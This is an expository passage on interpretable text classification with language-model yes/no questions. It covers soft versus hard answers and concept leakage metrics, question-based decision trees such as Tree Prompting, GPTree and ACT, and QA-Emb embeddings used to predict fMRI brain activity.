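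Counting a text as a "yes" when any of its chunks gets a "yes" also gives the answering model more chances to be wrong. If each chunk has a 5% chance of a false "yes" and the errors are independent, a text with four chunks has a 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% chance of a false "yes". Errors about the same patient probably tend to occur together, which would put the true rate between 5% and 18.5%. Probabilities drift upwards with more chunks in the same way. Longer notes have more chunks, so if sicker patients have longer notes, every feature partly measures length.

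Taking the maximum across chunks is wrong for questions about the whole text. One of the radiologist's questions was "Is this patient normal?", and a chunk about healthy lungs could produce a "yes" even if the next chunk mentioned an enlarged heart. Newer language models can read a whole note in one prompt, which is the better solution where the budget allows.

Questions can also be put to the model one at a time or in batches. The radiologist wrote 105 questions, so asking them one at a time takes 105 calls per chunk. Batches of ten, the size BC-LLM typically uses, would cut this to 11. But the model can only handle so many questions at once, and batching also lets one answer affect the next. Each token a language model writes depends on the ones before it, so a wrong "yes" to "Does the patient smoke?" can raise the probability of a "yes" to a later question about lung disease. A sensible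 compromise is to batch during the search, when most candidates will be thrown away, and then ask the remaining questions one at a time on a few hundred texts to see whether the answers change.

### Why soft answers predict better

McInerney and colleagues compared the two kinds of answer on four tasks. Three used hospital notes, with ten questions about common diagnoses and two broader ones: whether the patient has a chronic illness and whether the condition is life-threatening. The fourth used the radiologist's questions to classify X-ray reports. These are the AUROCs:

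| Task | Hard answers | Soft answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which conditions the patient has | 0.669 | 0.719 | 0.050 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.603 | 0.626 | 0.023 |
| Death in hospital | 0.719 | 0.806 | 0.088 |
| Findings in X-ray reports | 0.828 | 0.889 | 0.060 |

(The differences come from unrounded scores.)

Part of such a gap can come from a badly placed cut-off. Suppose Flan-T5 gives "yes" a probability of about 0.7 for patients without a disease and 0.9 for patients with it. If every hard answer is then "yes", the feature is useless, even though the soft answers separate the two groups perfectly. Moving the cut-off to 0.8 would fix the hard answers.

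Real uncertainty can also help the model predict. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) built an artificial dataset in which the concept is impossible to determine for one class and easy for the other, so an unsure answer is a good sign of the first class. Yes/no answers discard that information, and the final model was right only 51.9% of the time with them, compared with 99.7% with probabilities. If a clinical note contains "denies alcohol, wife disagrees", 0.5 records the evidence more accurately than 0 or 1.

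The worrying source is leakage, where a feature's value carries information that has nothing to do with the answer to its question. Feng and colleagues give the example of a bird with a blue breast. Asked whether the bird has a gray breast, a person would record 0. A soft model might record 0.2, because blue is closer to gray than white is. The final model can use the 0.2 to recognise a blue bird, while anyone reading its weights will think it relies on gray breasts.

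The results for death in hospital seem to contain some leakage. With only the ten diagnosis questions, soft answers reached 0.752, compared with 0.699 for hard answers and 0.697 for a model that used the hospital's own diagnosis codes. The soft answers therefore predicted death better than the recorded diagnoses did, though this isn't proof of leakage, because the codes contain errors and the intervals around these scores overlap. Adding the two broader questions then raised the soft score by 0.054 but the hard score by only 0.020. A graded answer to "Is the condition life-threatening?" is close to a risk score, and asking Flan-T5 directly whether the patient would die gave 0.816, about the same as the full soft model.

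### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage with mutual information. I(u; v) is the amount of uncertainty about v that disappears once u is known, measured here in bits. Let c be the true answer to a question, a the stored value and y the outcome. The value leaks information about the outcome if

I(a; y) > I(c; y)

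so that the stored value tells more about the outcome than the true answer does. Their score for one question is

CTL = max(0, [I(a; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

where H(y) is the total uncertainty about the outcome. CTL stands for concepts-task leakage, and the score for a model is the average over its questions.

A dataset might contain 100 birds, half from a species with blue breasts and half from one with white breasts, so H(y) is 1 bit. No bird has a gray breast, so c is always 0 and I(c; y) = 0. If the soft answer is 0.2 for every blue-breasted bird and 0 for every white-breasted one, it identifies the species perfectly, so I(a; y) is 1 bit and CTL is 1, the worst possible value. With hard answers and a cut-off of 0.5, every bird gets 0, so CTL is 0.

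Values can also leak information about each other. If the stored values for "gray breast" and "long tail" share more information than the true answers do (I(a₁; a₂) > I(c₁; c₂)), a reader can no longer treat them as separate facts. Parisini and colleagues call this interconcept leakage and score it in a similar way. They then tested how much accuracy was lost in models for images and tables of data when the true concepts replaced the predicted ones. In seven of eight experiments, leakage about the outcome tracked this loss more closely than interconcept leakage did.

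Accurate answers do not rule out leakage. Two models predicted which concepts were present in pictures of simple 3D shapes, and their predicted values were all correct after rounding. When the true values replaced the predicted ones, one model's final layer did as well as a layer trained on true concepts, but the other's did 67 percentage points worse. That second layer had learned to rely on small variations in the predicted values, which rounding removes.

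CTL can miss leakage when the answers are also inaccurate, because the errors remove information about the outcome while the leak adds some, and the score only shows the net result. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a different quantity, which measures what the stored values add for someone who already has the true answers:

I(y; a | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | a, c)

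To estimate it, an analyst trains one classifier on the reference answers and another on the reference answers plus the stored values, then compares their average log loss on new texts. Makonnen and colleagues tested the estimate mostly on artificial data. It generally fell as they reduced the leakage, but it was sometimes negative, which the true quantity cannot be. Both measures require reference answers. A model can also score low for a bad reason. *Measuring What Matters* reports a CTL of 0.0017 for an image model that hardly leaks through its concepts because it predicts the label from the image instead.

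Parisini and colleagues treat hard answers as free of leakage by definition, whereas Makonnen and colleagues cite earlier work that found a weaker form of leakage in them. The second view is safer for language models, because hard answers reduce leakage but don't eliminate it. If the answering model tends to return "yes" to "Does this patient live alone?" whenever a note describes someone frail, its errors carry information about frailty even when the answers are recorded as ones and zeros.

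### Does a frozen language model leak?

Most research on leakage concerns image models whose two parts train together. This training rewards any change to the concept values that improves the final prediction, and Parisini and colleagues found that leakage increased as they gave the concept labels less weight. A question-based model has no such training, because the answering model's weights stay fixed and it never sees the outcomes. Feng and colleagues accept occasional probabilities for this reason.

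Leakage can also occur without joint training. Lockhart and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which a network learned to recognise only the handwritten digits 3 and 4, from data that contained neither, so the correct answer to both questions was always "no". A second model then used the network's soft answers to predict whether each digit was odd or even, and was right 67.3% of the time. With hard answers, its accuracy was 50.5%, about the same as guessing. The network had learned nothing about odd and even numbers, but its low probabilities varied with the shape of the digit, and the second model used that variation.

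In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in a design that feeds scores from CLIP, a frozen model that rates how well a caption matches an image, straight into a linear final model. To measure leakage, they compared how well the CLIP scores and the true concepts predicted the label, starting with the concepts least related to the label. On their scale from 0 to 1, leakage was 0.81 for pictures of 3D shapes, 0.42 for celebrity faces and 0.01 for birds. A network trained on human concept labels had about the same leakage on faces (0.41). The low figure for birds is less reassuring because the model was also very poor at naming the species.

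CLIP scores measure similarity, so they are probably leakier than the probability of a "yes" from a model that understood the question. None of these studies measured CTL for a language model answering questions about text. The closest evidence comes from essay marking, where a rater's general impression can affect the scores for separate traits, such as organisation and word choice. This halo effect resembles interconcept leakage. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured it on two sets of school essays after allowing for the essays' overall quality. On the first set, the median halo correlation for the language models was 0.19, while the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. On the second, the models' median was 0.37, and the human raters had 0.53 and 0.59. Frozen models do show the effect, but people show it at least as strongly, so reference answers written by people may also leak.

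Freezing the language model does less to prevent leakage when its answers can carry a lot of information. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026), a frozen model describes an image in words and a classifier sees only the description. The paper calls this leakage-free by construction, but its program also has to delete class names from the descriptions, because a model that recognises a bird may name it. Fifty probabilities with several decimal places also leave plenty of room for hints about the class, unlike a single yes/no answer, which can't contain a name.

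Some leakage can return when a search tries hundreds of questions and keeps those whose soft answers best predict the outcome. Such a search will favour questions that leak, even though the answering model is never given the outcomes. BC-LLM tests candidates on held-out data, which protects against chance patterns but not against leaks, because leaks improve predictions on held-out data too. The effect should be weaker than in joint training, since a search can only select leaks that already exist. Using hard answers during the search removes most of the risk.

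A question that restates the outcome, such as "Is the patient at risk of death?", is a separate problem. CTL would not flag it, because even a correct answer would reveal a lot about who dies.

### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Nobody can list every concept that matters for a realistic task. If the list is incomplete, a model without leakage has to be less accurate, and its concepts still don't fully explain the outcome. Espinosa Zarlenga considers it more useful to ask whether leakage prevents people from understanding and correcting the model, and argues that it need not.

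In this account, leakage is "benign" if the extra information covers what the concepts leave out, and if the information about each concept sits in a separate part that a correction can change without erasing the rest. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for errors the model makes when given the true value of every concept.

On bird photographs with only 22 named concepts, a model with 500 additional unnamed numbers was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a model designed not to leak. The leaky model recognised the concepts almost equally well, and correcting them still improved its predictions. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two non-leaky models that differed only in their random starting point (4.5). If the non-leaky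 model counts as interpretable, the more accurate one seems to as well.

This is a good argument for adding information to a bottleneck, but a poor one for soft answers. A soft answer is a single number, so it can't hold the concept and the leaked information separately. Correcting the blue bird's "gray breast" value from 0.2 to 0 makes the answer right but also deletes the hint that the bird is blue, so the prediction may get worse. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that corrections must not overwrite the leaked information, and that some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections when concepts are missing.

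The gain of 26 percentage points came from numbers without names. The list of top weights also doesn't show how much those numbers contributed to a particular case, which matters most to someone who receives a prediction. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. If its value for tumour grade also encodes whether the cancer has spread, a doctor who corrects the grade changes the evidence about spread without knowing it.

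An analyst who needs the extra accuracy can add the information openly by giving the final model hard answers to the questions plus one column labelled "language model's own estimate of the risk". This meets the condition about separate parts, since correcting an answer doesn't change the estimate. Everyone can also see how much weight the estimate has. If it dominates, the questions explain little of the prediction.

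### Choosing between the two

Where token probabilities are available, a single run of the answering model gives both kinds of answer, so comparing them costs almost nothing:

1. Fit the same final model once with hard answers and once with soft answers, and compare them on texts not used for fitting. Compute an interval for the difference itself, since both models score the same texts. If the difference is negligible, use hard answers.
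2. If soft answers are better, choose a separate cut-off for each question on training texts with reference answers, and fit the hard version again. If this closes the gap, the original cut-off was the problem.
3. If a gap remains, switch one question at a time from hard to soft. Often a few questions will account for most of it.
4. For those questions, read the texts where the soft answer changes the prediction most. If the text is ambiguous about the question, the soft answer is recording real uncertainty. If a person would answer "no" without hesitation, the value probably leaks.
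5. As a check, take only the texts with a clear "no" and calculate how well the soft answer predicts the outcome among them. An AUROC well above or below 0.5 means that the value carries something other than the answer.

Suppose that, for patients who clearly live with family, the soft answers to "Does this patient live alone?" are about 0.15 for those who return to hospital and about 0.03 for the others. An analyst who reads the notes might find that the higher values belong to patients who need help washing and dressing. The analyst can then add the question "Does this patient need help with daily activities?" and store "lives alone" as a hard answer. The model keeps much of the extra accuracy, and a nurse can check both answers against the note.

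When the gap comes from real uncertainty, Lockhart and colleagues' method can preserve that uncertainty without the leakage. They switched off random parts of the network, rounded each answer to 0 or 1, and averaged over many repeats. On the dataset with undeterminable concepts, this raised accuracy from 51.9% to 95.2%. On another, where the concept is unrelated to the class, accuracy stayed at 49.7%, while ordinary soft answers reached a spurious 85.6%. Users of a commercial language model can't switch off parts of it, but they could reword the question several times, take a hard answer each time and store the average. Sampling one prompt repeatedly would not have the same effect, because the share of "yes" replies approaches the soft answer and so includes any leakage in it.

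## Building a decision tree whose splits are questions

A decision tree uses the answer to one question to choose the next, whereas a weighted sum needs an answer to every question. Each point with a question is a node, the first node is the root, and every path ends in a leaf that holds a prediction. Only the questions on a text's path need answers, so a doctor checking a prediction may have three answers to verify instead of ten. But a wrong answer near the root can send the text down a branch whose questions were chosen for other patients.

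### How a tree grows

The standard method, CART (classification and regression trees), dates from 1984. It tries every candidate question on the training texts, keeps the one that best separates the outcomes, and repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups. The procedure is greedy, meaning it takes the best split available now without checking whether another would allow better splits later.

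To compare questions, CART measures how mixed each group is. The usual measure is Gini impurity:

G = 1 − (p1² + p2² + … + pK²)

Here pk is the share of the group that belongs to class k. G is the chance that two random draws from the group belong to different classes. It is 0 when all the texts belong to the same class and 0.5 when they are split evenly between two classes.

For example, 40 of 100 discharge notes might come from patients who returned to hospital. The impurity of the full set is then 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48. The answering model returns "yes" to "Has the patient missed medication?" for 50 notes, 35 of them from returning patients, and "no" for the other 50, 5 of them from returning patients. The "yes" group has an impurity of 1 − 0.7² − 0.3² = 0.42 and the "no" group 1 − 0.1² − 0.9² = 0.18. The average, weighted by each group's share of the notes, is 0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.18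 = 0.30.

Another candidate, "Is the patient on dialysis?", might get only ten "yes" answers, all for patients who returned. That group is pure, but the other 90 notes still include 30 returning patients, so the weighted impurity is 0.40. The program therefore splits on the medication question first and may use the dialysis question further down. It stops dividing a group that is pure, too small, or at the depth limit. That group becomes a leaf, which predicts the group's most common outcome or gives that outcome's share, such as a 70% risk.

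Growing a tree greedily can miss questions that only help in pairs. Suppose patients return exactly when they need a blood thinner and don't take one, or take one and don't need it. If all four combinations are equally common, neither "Does the patient need a blood thinner?" nor "Does the patient take one?" lowers the impurity by itself. The program may never choose either question for a split, although together they would predict perfectly who returns.

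The candidate questions can come from a fixed list that the language model has already answered for every example. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) uses such a list to find out why AI agents succeed or fail. A language model proposes features that distinguish the agents' logged actions, each run becomes a row of zeros and ones, and CART grows a tree that predicts how the run ended. A language model can instead write new questions at each node, based on the texts that reached it. This takes more computation, but it can find questions that matter only within a subgroup, such as patients with a cough.

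### Tree Prompting and its readability

In Tree Prompting (Morris et al., 2023), each candidate split is a prompt. The program runs the prompt on every text, and a fixed rule called a verbalizer turns the language model's output into a 0 or a 1. One verbalizer compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and another compares those of class names such as "Positive" and "Negative". CART then chooses among the prompts as it would among any other features.

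The prompts come in several kinds. A few-shot prompt is a few randomly chosen labelled training texts, followed by the text to classify. People write the instruction prompts, and GPT-3.5 adds paraphrases. Dynamic prompts come from a new search at each node, in which a language model proposes prompts that fit the texts at that node.

The main results use few-shot prompts on 13 classification datasets. With GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a single few-shot prompt reached 69.7% accuracy and a tree reached 82.9%. The better of two methods that combined 40 prompts without a tree reached 80.4%. The tree needed only 8.9 calls per text on average, and trees for the other models needed between 6 and 9. Trees need few calls because each text follows a single path, so a tree with three levels can hold seven prompts but uses at most three on any text. Combining many trees raised GPT-J's accuracy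 to 84.0% but required about 32 calls.

Some of the other figures are unreliable. For GPT-2 Small, the paper's text gives an improvement from 44.3% to 60.5%, while its results table gives 45.6% and 66.7%. The table's tree results for GPT-2 XL match those for GPT-2 Medium on all 13 datasets, which is almost certainly a copying error. The rows for GPT-J and Llama 2 have no such problems and support the same conclusion.

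These accuracy figures all come from trees with few-shot nodes, which a person could not read because the nodes contain no question. Instruction prompts are readable, but in the example tree for emotions in tweets, the question at the root is whether the emotion is love, and a question lower down is whether it is anger. Because these questions just name the class labels, a reader learns the order in which the tree considers the classes but not what in the tweet points to love. Dynamic prompts could be more informative, but Morris and colleagues illustrate them with a tree for film reviews and give no accuracy for it.

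In a smaller comparison, Morris and colleagues measured AUROC on five datasets for readable instruction prompts and few-shot prompts, allowing at most five calls per text. Instruction prompts scored higher on all five datasets with GPT-2, but few-shot prompts scored higher on four with the stronger GPT-J. This suggests that choosing readable prompts can lower performance with the stronger model but not with the weaker one, though someone had to write the instruction prompts for each dataset.

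*GPTree* (Xiong, Ihlamur and colleagues, 2024) makes every node a plain question. The task was to pick out startup founders whose companies would later be worth more than $500 million. GPT-4o-mini summarises what successful founders have in common, 250 profiles at a time, and then proposes up to three questions for each field in the profile. The program keeps the question with the lowest weighted impurity. Afterwards, investors can collapse a node or have the model rebuild a branch on their advice. These changes raised precision, the share of selected founders who succeeded, from 37.3% to 40.8%, but the tree found fewer of the successful founders, and a score combining the two measures barely changed. The trees could also be up to 18 questions deep, and few people could keep in mind what that many questions mean in combination.

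### Improving each question through written feedback

GPTree chooses among questions that the model has already written. Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, rewrite a single question until it separates the outcomes well. Their Agentic Classification Tree, revised in 2026, applies to each node the kind of error-guided revision that other methods apply to whole question lists. The search at every node starts from the same neutral wording, "Based on the provided example, does it belong to the positive class?" The language model doesn't know what the positive class is, so it has to find a useful question from the training texts:

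1. The language model answers the current question about every training text at the node, and the program calculates the weighted Gini impurity.
2. The program splits the "yes" group into positive and negative cases. The language model reads up to 50 of each and describes one or two characteristics that distinguish them. It does the same for the "no" group.
3. Given the impurity and both descriptions, the language model writes a critique of the question.
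4. TextGrad, a tool that improves prompts through written feedback, turns the critique into an editing instruction and produces a new question.
5. After 10 or 20 rounds, the program keeps the question with the lowest impurity and divides the texts.

Each new question must be clear, answerable with yes or no, and substantially different from the last. It can use "and" or "or" at most twice, and it cannot include vague words such as "might". Grari and colleagues mostly limit the tree to two to four levels.

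The worked example distinguishes tuberculosis from allergic sinusitis using short descriptions of symptoms, half from each disease. The neutral question gives an impurity of 0.495, hardly better than the 0.5 of a random split. The feedback is that tuberculosis patients in the "no" group were coughing blood or had high fevers. The next version, about severe symptoms such as coughing blood, weight loss or high fever, lowers the impurity to 0.470. After a critique that this is too broad, a question about coughing up blood alone gives 0.468. That is still a weak split, equivalent to two equal groups in which 63% and 37% of the patients have tuberculosis, so most of the tree's accuracy has to come from later splits.

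Rewriting at every node takes many calls. The nodes on each level divide the training texts among themselves, so a tree with four levels, 20 rounds per node and 600 texts can need 4 × 20 × 600 = 48,000 answers, plus the calls for feedback. Grari and colleagues used small models, which keep this affordable. A tree with three levels and 20 rounds cost $5.58 with GPT-4.1 mini and $36.11 with the full GPT-4.1.

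Deeper questions also have fewer texts to learn from. If the root has 600 texts and every split is even, each fourth-level question has only 75, and picking the best of 20 wordings on so few texts easily fits chance patterns. In a larger test with 1,994 tuberculosis and sinusitis cases, a small model called Gemma got 74.8% right in training and 72.8% on new texts with a five-level tree. With eight levels, training accuracy rose to 81.4%, but accuracy on new texts fell to 71.9%.

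### How accurate the rewritten trees are

Grari and colleagues tested the method on five tasks with four small language models, and compared it with classifiers that learn from the labelled texts without asking any questions. One is a CART tree on weighted word counts. RuleFit, another, adds up short if-then rules about the same counts. A third is BERT, fine-tuned for each task, which is not readable. These are the percentages of test texts classified correctly, with the tree settings that did best on average for each task:

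| Task | Question tree, average of four models | Question tree, GPT-4.1 mini | Word-count tree | RuleFit | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis or sinusitis | 72.8 | 82.3 | 78.8 | 80.2 | 90.3 |
| Spam | 99.0 | 99.5 | 92.7 | 97.0 | 99.5 |
| Attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules | 93.4 | 98.8 | 92.8 | 96.8 | 98.4 |
| Bank customers who leave | 65.2 | 68.7 | 63.2 | 63.0 | 71.7 |
| Film reviews | 95.1 | 96.3 | 66.8 | 75.2 | 90.2 |

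On the medical task, question trees are less accurate on average than a tree that only counts words. The question tree with GPT-4.1 mini, the best of the four models, scores two points higher than RuleFit, but each score is based on 600 test texts and has a margin of error of about three points. In the larger test, the word-count tree reached 85.5% and GPT-4.1 mini 81.4%, so the question tree was still less accurate with more data. This is probably because the texts come from DDXPlus, a database of artificial patients whose symptoms are described in stock phrases. If nearly every mention of a blocked nose contains the word "nasal", counting that word works very well. Real doctors' notes are less uniform, so this result may not hold for them.

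The tree's 99.0% accuracy on spam is impressive, but it is weak evidence that the tree structure helps. With the settings in the table, the tree asked an average of only 1.14 questions per spam text, so one well-written question settled most cases. On film reviews, the tree did about as well as asking the language models for the label directly, which gave between 94% and 95% accuracy depending on the prompt. The rules for new questions don't forbid one that restates the class, so an analyst should read a tree's questions before crediting its accuracy to its structure.

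Grari and colleagues also trained CART on the language model's answers to a fixed list of concepts. This averaged 64.7% on the medical task and 58.1% on film reviews. The list was probably poor, because 58.1% is close to guessing and other researchers' question lists do well on this kind of task. It is therefore still unclear whether writing questions node by node, which takes extra calls to the language model, works better than using a good fixed list.

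### Trees from guidelines, definitions and general knowledge

Several recent projects derive the tree's structure from sources other than labelled texts. *A Fully Automated Pipeline for Conversational Discourse Annotation* (2025) starts from written definitions of the labels for utterances in a dialogue. A language model repeatedly divides the labels into two groups and writes a question that separates them. Its prompt forbids questions about the labels themselves and catch-all groups such as "other". The first rule would also improve the emotion tree described above, whose questions are the same as its labels.

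Clinical guidelines are decision procedures that medical experts have already agreed on. *CPGPrompt* (2026) has a language model convert them into trees, which people then check against the original. Nodes with several criteria caused some of the mistakes. A migraine diagnosis, for example, requires at least two of three listed features, and the model sometimes got such numbers wrong. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) uses the language model only to read the patient's record and fill in the values that the guideline needs. Ordinary code does the arithmetic and follows the branches, so the same values always lead to the same path. The model can still misread the record, but a reader can tell such a mistake from one in the logic.

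*From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) has the language model write rules as code. It argues that GPTree and similar methods, which ask a model every question about every text, become expensive on large datasets and give answers that vary between runs. Code avoids both problems when the fact is already in a column or follows a fixed pattern. But code can't determine whether a note describes someone with nobody at home to help, and questions like that are the reason to use a language model.

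A language model can even design a tree without seeing any data. In *Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models*, Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk (2025) give the model the names and descriptions of a table's columns. The model suggests splits such as "glucose above 140" and estimates the probability of diabetes in each group, and a program calculates each group's Gini impurity from these probabilities. The program then combines the two impurities with a harmonic mean, 2·G1·G2/(G1 + G2), which ignores the size of the groups. In the readmission example, the dialysis question would score 0 because one of its groups is pure, and the medication question would score 0.25. Since lower scores are better, the dialysis question would be chosen over the medication question, even though the medication question separates the patients better overall.

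*From Prompts to Trees* (October 2026) compares several such methods that use few or no labelled rows. On a diabetes table, building a tree step by step took about 108,000 tokens, compared with about 4,000 for writing it directly. The finished trees don't use a language model, so there are no model answers that could be wrong, but the trees only work on data that is already in a table.

### How one wrong answer spreads

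When a language model answers the questions at prediction time, its errors accumulate along the path. If each answer is right with probability a and errors are independent, all d answers on a path are right with probability a^d. With 95% accuracy, all the answers are right 86% of the time on a path of three questions, 66% on a path of eight, and 40% on a path of 18, the depth limit of GPTree.

This calculation sometimes overstates the effect of wrong answers. A text sent down the wrong branch can still reach a leaf with the right prediction. Errors also tend to cluster in badly written notes, so more of the other notes pass through the tree without an error than would if errors were independent.

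An error's position in the tree matters too. In the example with 100 notes, patients on the "yes" side of the medication question have a 70% risk of returning, and those on the "no" side have a 10% risk. A wrong "no" at the root puts a high-risk patient in the low-risk group. The remaining questions were chosen for that group, and even perfect answers to them can't undo the error. An error at the last node only puts the patient in the neighbouring leaf. The root question therefore deserves the most careful testing.

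In *Decomposing Visual Classification*, Elmansoury, Mesabah and colleagues (2025) found that question trees made image classification much less accurate. GPT-4o recognised 65.97% of German traffic signs when asked for the class directly, but only 50.10% when it worked through a tree. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 91.5% to 34.6%. Yet when they told the model which sign it was looking at, it gave the right answer to 98.2% of the questions on the correct path.

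That last figure measures whether the model knows what a sign looks like, not whether it can see the features in a blurred photograph. The deepest path in the tree had 16 levels. If the answers were independent and 98.2% accurate, 75% of such paths would still be free of errors, so the model must have answered much less accurately on real images. The order of the questions also caused some errors. The question about a pedestrian came before the one about a pedestrian with a child, so every sign showing both ended up in the plain pedestrian class. Including the earlier questions and answers in the prompt made the results worse. Elmansoury and colleagues recommend wide, shallow trees that begin with simple features such as shape and colour. Text may be easier for a language model than blurred signs, but errors would still accumulate along long paths.

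An analyst can reduce the harm from uncertain answers by sending a text down both branches and weighting each branch's risk by the probability of its answer. If the probability of "yes" at the root is 0.6, the estimated risk is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10% = 46%, rather than 70% or 10%. The language model must then answer questions on both sides of the tree, and the leakage problem of soft answers returns, so this method makes most sense for one or two questions near the top whose answers are uncertain.

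### Choosing between a tree and a weighted sum

In a weighted sum, a wrong answer changes the log-odds by that question's weight but doesn't affect the other terms. In the earlier readmission model, for example, the answer about living alone still counted in full when the answering model missed the medication problem. A weighted sum can still make large errors if one weight dominates.

Griffin, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Rule Forest*, compared whole methods on the founder data. They had GPT-4o-mini write yes/no questions about founders, counted every question equally, and predicted success if enough answers were "yes", typically six out of eight. They also fitted a logistic regression with learned weights and ran GPTree on the same 8,204 founders, of whom 158 had succeeded. Three of GPTree's four authors worked on this study, so they had no obvious reason to put the tree at a disadvantage.

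| Method | Precision | Share of successes found | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight vote | 10.3% | 8.0% | 0.097 |
| Learned weights | 11.2% | 6.6% | 0.098 |
| GPTree | 6.8% | 9.5% | 0.071 |

F0.5 combines the first two columns and weights precision more heavily. The tree scores lowest, but its score varied by about 0.02 between test splits, and it used different questions from the other two methods. The result is therefore stronger evidence against GPTree as a whole than against trees in general. Griffin and colleagues also didn't check the answers against the profiles, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from wrong answers along the tree's paths.

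The comparison between voting and learned weights is cleaner because both used the same pool of questions. When Griffin and colleagues reduced the number of successful founders, the regression's F0.5 fell to 0.043 while the vote's stayed at 0.088. With only 15 successes, two regressions fitted to different parts of the data shared only 13% of their chosen questions, while two votes shared 51%. So few positive cases don't provide enough information to estimate separate weights. The problem is worse for a tree, because each split leaves even fewer positives in the nodes below it.

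Trees are also a clumsy way to add up evidence. A tree needs 84 leaves to reproduce the rule "at least six of these eight answers are yes". A weighted sum is better when each answer contributes something regardless of the others, as with the food, service and price in a restaurant review. It is also safer when the answering model often makes mistakes or positive cases are rare.

A tree is better than a weighted sum when the meaning of one answer depends on another. How long a cough has lasted matters only for patients who have a cough, and taking a blood thinner can be good or bad depending on whether the patient needs it. Trees also suit procedures people already follow in steps, such as clinical guidelines, and cases where somebody must verify every answer behind a decision. A tree asks fewer questions per text, which saves money if each question needs its own call. But if the model can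 reliably answer ten questions in one prompt, a weighted sum of those ten answers needs only one call, while a tree with three levels may need three in a row.

With a fixed list of questions, an analyst can fit a decision tree and a weighted sum to the same table of answers in seconds, so there is no need to choose between them in advance. If a shallow tree predicts clearly better on new texts, the effect of some answers probably depends on other answers. The analyst can keep the tree, or look for the branch that captures this dependence and add it to the weighted sum as a single feature, such as "needs a blood thinner but does not take one".

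## Building embeddings from yes/no answers

The table of answers behind a tree or a weighted sum can also serve as an embedding, the fixed-length list of numbers that represents a text. Programs feed this list into a regression to predict something, or compare the lists of two texts to judge how similar the texts are. In 2024, Benara and colleagues proposed QA-Emb, a readable embedding in which every number is the answer to one yes/no question. The first number might be the answer to "Does the input mention time?" and the second to "Does the sentence include dialogue?"

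Most of the final models described so far used fewer than 50 questions. A general-purpose embedding needs hundreds or thousands, and having a language model answer them all for every text usually takes too much compute. Substitutes that need less compute score well, but they change what an answer represents.

### Predicting brain activity from 674 questions

Benara and colleagues tested QA-Emb on recordings of three people who each listened to 20 or more hours of podcast stories in an fMRI scanner. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, which follows nearby brain activity with a delay of several seconds. It divides the brain into small volumes called voxels, about 100,000 for each listener. The task was to predict the signal in every voxel from the words the person had just heard:

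1. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions in response to six prompts. Some prompts asked for general properties of a text or of sentences in a first-person story. One asked GPT-4 to draw on the neuroscience literature, and another showed it sentences from the stories along with questions it had already written.
2. At each word of a story, the program took the last ten words as a snippet. Two small open language models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B, answered the questions about each snippet, and the program averaged their answers.
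3. The program matched the answers to the scanner's timing and added delayed copies of them, because the blood response lags behind the words.
4. It condensed the 100,000 voxels into 100 patterns of activity (principal components).
5. An elastic net chose the useful questions, and a ridge regression fitted the final weights.

Ridge regression picks the weights θ that minimise

Σ (measured signal − θ·v)² + λ Σ θj²

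where v is the list of answers and λ sets the penalty on large weights. The elastic net adds a second penalty, proportional to Σ |θj|, which pushes the weights of unhelpful questions to exactly zero. The version in this study keeps or drops a question for all 100 patterns at once, so every voxel ends up with the same list of questions but its own weights.

The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured signals during two stories held back for testing, averaged over all voxels. QA-Emb scored 0.116. This accounts for only about 1.3% of the variation in a signal, but fMRI is noisy and the average includes many voxels that hardly respond to language. Opaque embeddings did not do much better. BERT scored between 0.106 and 0.111, depending on the number of delayed copies, and embeddings from the LLaMA language models scored between 0.085 and 0.121, depending on the model, the layer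 and the delays. When Benara and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the best LLaMA setting for each listener, QA-Emb scored about 7% lower than LLaMA.

The interpretable baseline was Eng1000, an embedding of 985 numbers that neuroscientists had designed for this kind of data. Each number measures how often the words in the text occur near a particular common word. Benara and colleagues report that QA-Emb improves on Eng1000 by 26%, but their results table lists 0.114 for QA-Emb and 0.097 for Eng1000, a gain of about 18%. Comparing QA-Emb's average with eight delayed copies (0.116) to Eng1000's score with eight (0.092) does give a gain of 26%. Eng1000 does better when the number of delays can vary, so 18% is the fairer figure. The conference version, *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings for Language Neuroscience by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024), repeats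 both the 26% and the table unchanged.

A stricter elastic net left just 29 questions, so the model's whole input fits on one page. For one listener, these questions scored 0.122, compared with 0.118 for all 985 features of Eng1000. The larger question set scored 0.136 for the same listener, so shortening the list did lower the score. This listener's brain was also the easiest of the three to predict.

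Ridge regression splits weight between near-duplicate questions, so the page's importance scores can understate a topic's importance. The last two questions on the page ask whether the sentence "mentions" or "references" a specific location or place. They have the lowest scores on the page, 0.547 and 0.545, on a scale where the top question (about skepticism or disbelief) scores 1. If the two questions always had the same answer, a single merged question would score about 1.09 and rank first.

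The weights also give a map of the brain for each question. The map for "Does the sentence involve a description of a physical environment or setting?" highlights regions that earlier experiments had linked to places, and the map for grammatical complexity resembles the known language network. Other maps, such as the one for physical actions, have little precedent. These could be discoveries or artefacts, and new experiments are needed to tell which.

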